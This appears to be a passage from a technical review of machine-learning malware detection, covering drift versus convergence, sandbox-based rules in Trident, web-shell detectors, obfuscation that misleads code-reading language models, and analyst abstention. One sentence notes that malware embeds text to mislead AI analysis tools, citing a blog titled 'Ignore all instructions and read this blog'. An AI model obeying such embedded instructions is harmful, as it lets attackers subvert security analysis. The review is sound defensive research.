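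Attackers probably find it harder to get access to the detector and to keep modified malware working. MalGuise needs the detector's score after each change, which a product may not reveal, and the changes must not break the malware. Bettaieb and colleagues say that changing malware to evade a behaviour-based detector is much harder without the source code. These difficulties may explain why laboratory attacks succeed more often than malware in the field seems to converge with goodware, although no study here measured both.

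Malware authors who hide their code in an unusual part of the feature space have to find another gap in the detector's coverage after each update. Matching common goodware in every feature the detector uses is harder, but it lets authors keep the same disguise.

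## Changing what the detector observes

When malware matches goodware on every feature a detector uses, retraining on those features cannot separate the two, but a new measurement may. The new measurement has its own drawbacks, and malware authors may learn to imitate goodware on it too.

### How a new feature separates converged classes

Let x be the features a detector already uses and u a new one. If malware and goodware have exactly the same distribution over x, then

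TV on x and u together = average over x of TV(M(u | x), B(u | x))

Here M(u | x) is the distribution of the new feature among malicious programs with the vector x, and B(u | x) is the corresponding distribution for benign ones. Suppose u is a yes-or-no feature that is present in 70% of malicious programs and 5% of benign ones, whatever their other features. The total variation distance (TV) then rises from 0 to 0.65. If u only restates x, for example by giving file size in kilobytes instead of bytes, TV stays at 0.

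*Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues in a team led from the University of Illinois, illustrates the idea with a hypothetical ransomware detector. The detector uses two features, the number of times a program writes to files and the complexity of its call graph (a map of which functions call which). The values of both features change over time in ransomware and in benign software. Recent ransomware also starts to use a new encryption library, so adding a third feature that records whether the library is present lets a flat boundary separate the classes cleanly. The separation would last only until legitimate developers adopted the library or ransomware authors dropped it.

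### Do detectors decay because they lack new features?

Chen and colleagues then tested whether new features matter in practice and found that they made little difference. They collected about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Every month they trained a neural network on the previous three months of apps and tested it on the next month. For one version they always used the same 20,000 features, selected from the first three months of 2015, while for the other they selected a new 20,000 each month.

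The two versions had almost the same F1 scores throughout, and the fixed features did slightly better in the later years. A model that the researchers never retrained got steadily worse. Over the same period, the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app, but these were enough to match the other version's F1 scores. The result was the same for Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, where the fixed features gave an F1 score of 0.93.

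This is strong evidence that most of the decay in these datasets was drift on existing features, which retraining could correct. It weakens the practical case for constantly adding features, but it doesn't contradict the ransomware illustration. A third feature is most useful when the first two no longer separate the classes, and the old features still separated these classes well. The new features were also the same kind as the old ones, such as function names and web addresses found in the file, and did not include a sandbox recording or publisher information.

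The data may also have understated the overlap, because Chen and colleagues left out Android apps that only one to three antivirus products flagged. Those apps probably include malware that resembles goodware.

New features did help in one case, when DroidEvolver, the self-updating Android detector, was learning from its own predictions and had an F1 score of only 0.6 to 0.7. With correct labels, its score was above 0.8 whether or not the feature set grew.

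### Combining the file with its behaviour

A sandbox recording can add information that no static feature contains, such as the actions of code that a program downloads after it starts. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, combine such recordings with static features. They used the BODMAS collection of Windows programs and built the system from the first month of data:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the sandbox report of each malicious training program and writes rules for the behaviours that distinguish it from benign software.
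2. The researchers run each rule on 7,006 benign programs and discard it if it flags any of them. They also discard rules that fail to run properly or miss the program they came from. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 survived.
3. A clustering algorithm groups rules with similar names, so that several rules for one behaviour count only once.
4. For a new program, the rules give a verdict of "benign" if no group matches, "malicious" if more than six groups match, and "uncertain" otherwise.
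5. Trident takes a majority vote between this verdict, a decision-tree model on EMBER's static features, and Gemini's own reading of the sandbox report. It asks Gemini only when the other two disagree.

The table gives averages over the following twelve months. "Retrained monthly" means the static model also learned from correct labels for 1% of the previous month's files.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
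|---|---|---|
| Static features, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static features, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behaviour rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident's advantage over the static model grew with time: the static model's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year, while Trident's stayed at about 0.975. In the last test month, the static model missed 15% of malware from families it had trained on, while the behaviour rules missed 3%. Saul and colleagues suggest that malware authors can easily change a file's static features, even by accident, but seldom invent a new way to hide files or survive a restart.

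These results concern drift more than convergence. Monthly retraining recovered most of the lost detection without new features, and the retrained model's rates imply a TV of at least 0.957 on the static features. Trident's advantage is that it stays accurate without new labels. Its vote used the old static model instead of the retrained one, so the results don't measure what behaviour adds once the static model is up to date.

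Gemini could have seen BODMAS in training, since the dataset is several years older than the model. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the rule-writing with malware from 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 test programs, close to the 94.2% that rules alone caught on BODMAS, so memorisation probably does not explain the detection rate. The researchers could not obtain new benign programs, so the false-positive rate on current software is unknown.

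The main drawback of sandboxing is the time it takes. A run can last five minutes or more, so one sandbox can process at most about 288 programs a day. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, and running them all at that speed would require more than 15,000 sandboxes working continuously. Saul and colleagues expect operators to settle easy cases with faster methods first. Coverage is also limited. Usable sandbox reports existed for 87% of the malicious files in BODMAS but only 53% of the benign ones.

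### Reading web shells in more than one way

A script's text can also provide several kinds of evidence. The web-shell detector in *ShellForge* (Ding, 2026) has three parts, which separately process a PHP script's source code, the types of nodes in its syntax tree, and overall statistics such as randomness and the number of calls to risky functions. The table shows results on a random tenth of a public dataset. The false-positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and the size of the test set.

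| Input to the detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| Syntax tree | 95.8% | 21% |
| Source code | 96.6% | 2.0% |
| All three | 99.2% | 0.5% |

The syntax tree alone gives many false alarms, but it improves the detector when combined with the other two inputs. All three come from the same file, so the syntax tree and the third input would be unnecessary if the detector could read the full source perfectly. They can help because it reads at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text) and replaces long strings with a placeholder.

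Even with all three inputs, the detector relied heavily on obfuscation as a sign of malice. It wrongly flagged 86.24% of 1,090 obfuscated but harmless scripts. Ding made these scripts by using a language model to remove the malicious behaviour from web shells while keeping the obfuscation. Training the detector on such scripts, labelled benign, cut the false-positive rate to 2.02%.

This training did not change what the detector observed. If the harmless scripts in the test were new to the detector, its features must already have been enough to distinguish harmful from harmless obfuscation, and the old model had failed to learn the difference. In that case, the classes had not converged on those features, so an operator with a similar problem should try better training examples before adding new measurements.

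The size of the improvement is uncertain. Ding describes the 1,090 test scripts as held out, but the training process also produced exactly 1,090 harmless scripts, so the two sets may be the same. The detector may also have learned to recognise the language model's edits, which commercially protected code would not contain. The improvement came with a fall in F1 score on ordinary scripts from 0.9930 to 0.9805.

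In *Can LLMs Handle WebShell Detection?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to direct general-purpose language models to the relevant parts of a script. Web shells in their collection averaged about 31,000 tokens, and the longest had almost 1.4 million, far more than the models could read at once, so a malicious passage could lie in a part the model never received. Their method finds calls to functions that can run commands, contact other machines or hide data, and extracts the code around each call. It fills any remaining space with other parts of the script and adds one labelled example with similar risky calls.

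With whole scripts as input, GPT-4 detected 86.0% of the web shells and raised no false alarms. Using the extracted code raised detection to 96.8%, and adding a well-chosen example raised it to 98.7%, still with no false alarms. Together, these changes raised GPT-4's F1 score from 92.46% to 99.35%, compared with 98.87% for the best model trained specifically for the task. A random example instead lowered the F1 score to 76.2%.

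The percentages are consistent with a test set of roughly 800 scripts, of which 157 were web shells. If so, zero false alarms among some 650 benign scripts is still compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 0.5%. The two classes were also already far apart, since about 85% of the web shells but 15% of the benign scripts contained a function that can execute text as code. That feature alone gives a TV of about 0.7. The test is therefore better evidence that extraction helps a model find what is in a long file than that extraction helps it separate classes that look alike. Han and colleagues read the calls from the text without running the scripts, and they acknowledge that advanced obfuscation could still defeat the method.

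### Behaviour on real computers

Sandbox evasion also limits Trident. Most of the malware its rules missed had very short sandbox reports, because the programs had either detected the sandbox or crashed. The static model doesn't need a successful run, so it could still catch some of these programs. This is a good reason to combine static and sandbox evidence, but combining them won't help with malware that also looks benign as a file.

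The usual tests may greatly overstate how well behaviour separates malware from benign programs. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses about a million recordings of 26,000 programs from computers protected by an antivirus company. The malware among them had got past the company's defences at the time and infected real machines. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

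| Recordings used for training | Recordings used for testing | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

Part of the gap arises because antivirus products use signatures and static models first, so only the hard cases reach a behaviour detector. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of programs to allow for this, detection by the sandbox-trained models fell from 95% to about 60%. Much of the rest comes from the environment. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops almost at once, so models trained on sandbox recordings learn to associate very short recordings with malware. That pattern is absent on real computers, where the same program also behaves differently from one machine to the next.

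A 49% detection rate is better than it looks because it applies to malware that the earlier checks missed. If those checks let through 4% of all malware, catching half of that would cut the miss rate to about 2%. But the program has to run on the user's machine before the detector can judge it, so it may do some damage first. Only a company with software on many customers' computers can collect the training data. Further changes to the training method raised detection only to about 52%, and it is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from overlap and how much from poor learning.

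Even a complete recording of a program's behaviour can be ambiguous. The Cork researchers' archiving script, for example, does what a nightly backup would do. In one of Trident's tests, Gemini classified a benign program as malware partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule for that behaviour flagged 158 of the 7,006 benign programs, or 2.3%, so the filter removed the rule. The filter reduces such false alarms, but the remaining rules can't detect malware that does only what some benign program does.

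### Obfuscation against language models

Language models that read code can mistake obfuscation for evidence of harm. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) tested three models on 40 C functions, half of which had a security vulnerability. Each model judged the functions before and after a compiler tool obfuscated them. The tool complicates code without changing what it does, for instance by adding branches that never run.

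| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, before and after | Secure functions wrongly flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85%, 80% | 25%, 75% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 75%, 80% | 40%, 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70%, 90% | 40%, 70% |

The models still flagged most of the vulnerable functions, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. For GPT-4o, the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate shrank from 60 percentage points to 5, which is close to chance. With 20 functions in each group, one changed answer moves a rate by five points. The models are also no longer current, and the test used vulnerable code rather than malware.

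The obfuscation did not change what the functions do, so these errors come from a limit of the readers, not from an overlap between the programs. Ding's results suggest that training on harmless obfuscated code could reduce such errors. A sandbox would record much the same actions with or without the obfuscation. Some malware now poses a different problem by carrying text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse it, as Fetterman (2026) describes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*.

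### Evidence from outside the code

Information about a program's publisher, source or users can separate cases that the file alone cannot. Facts about how a file reached a computer are not computed from the file, so the data-processing inequality's limit on file features does not apply to them.

Remote-administration tools show the benefit most clearly. In the earlier example, a tool had 30 malicious copies and 99 benign ones, so a given copy had only a 23% chance of being malicious. Suppose the computers' owners list the machines on which they allow the tool, and the list covers 95% of the benign copies and 5% of the malicious ones. That would leave 28 or 29 malicious copies and about 5 benign ones off the list, so an unlisted copy would have an 85% chance of being malicious. The list works because it records the owner's consent, on which the label depends. Somebody has to keep the list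 up to date, and every forgotten entry causes a false alarm.

A digital signature identifies a file's publisher and is quick to check. The benign program that changed proxy settings in the Trident study had a valid signature and a registered copyright notice, and no product on VirusTotal flagged it. Saul and colleagues had removed static analysis information from the reports given to Gemini, so the signature was probably missing from its input. But the malware in the TamperedChef campaign also had valid signatures. A publisher's record over several years is harder to fake than a new certificate, though relying on it would penalise new developers and fail when an intruder steals an established publisher's account.

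Low prevalence, meaning that few computers have a given program, is weak evidence that the program is malicious. In the count that Raff and Nicholas cite, nearly all applications appeared on only one machine. Even if all malware were that rare, a detector that flagged every application found on a single machine would also flag the great majority of benign applications. High prevalence is more useful as a reason to trust a program, but it takes time to build up, so it can't help the first people who install a new program.

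None of these studies measured how much publisher, distribution or prevalence data would improve a detector whose other features had converged. The case for using such data rests on the argument about information and on examples like these.

### Leaving the decision to an analyst

A detector can also leave a program unclassified and pass it to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A case is ambiguous if either label is plausible, and novel if the training data contained little or nothing like it (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). Convergence produces ambiguous cases, while drift often produces novel ones. A check for ambiguity could therefore reject converged programs that a distance-based conformal evaluator accepts.

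Rejecting more cases usually lowers the error rate on the rest, but it helps much less after convergence. In the worked example, suppose the operator sends the most ambiguous half of all programs to analysts. Before any change, the error rate on the other half would be 4.0%, compared with 15.9% for all programs. After convergence, the analysts would have just as much work, but the error rate on the other half would be 34%, compared with 40.1% for all programs.

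Passing a case on is also useless if the analyst sees only the same features as the detector. An analyst can improve on the detector by running the program for longer, reading the code or asking the computer's owner who installed it. Abstention therefore allows better information to be gathered for a few cases when gathering it for all of them would take too much work.

Choosing those cases is difficult in practice. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android malware classifiers and four versions of Transcendent over 30 months. Each month, analysts labelled between 50 and 400 apps for retraining, and the system aimed to withhold a verdict on the same number of other apps. For most classifiers, the F1 score on the remaining apps was lower than the score without abstention, but it was higher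 for all four versions of Transcendent.

Abstention can lower the F1 score if the classifier is unsure about programs it has classified correctly. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 malicious apps and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.84. If it then sets aside 30 of the malicious apps it caught, the score on the rest drops to 0.77. Herzog and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in CADE, whose errors were concentrated among apps that it rated as typical of its training data. Kaya and colleagues also tried rejection on recordings from real computers. Rejection did not help enough, and it set aside a high proportion of the benign programs as well as the malware.

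Using the earlier upper estimate of analysts' time, reviewing 400 rejected apps a month would take about 25 full-time analysts, and labelling another 400 for retraining would take about 25 more. Until an analyst reviews a rejected app, the operator must either block it, which delays legitimate software, or let it run.
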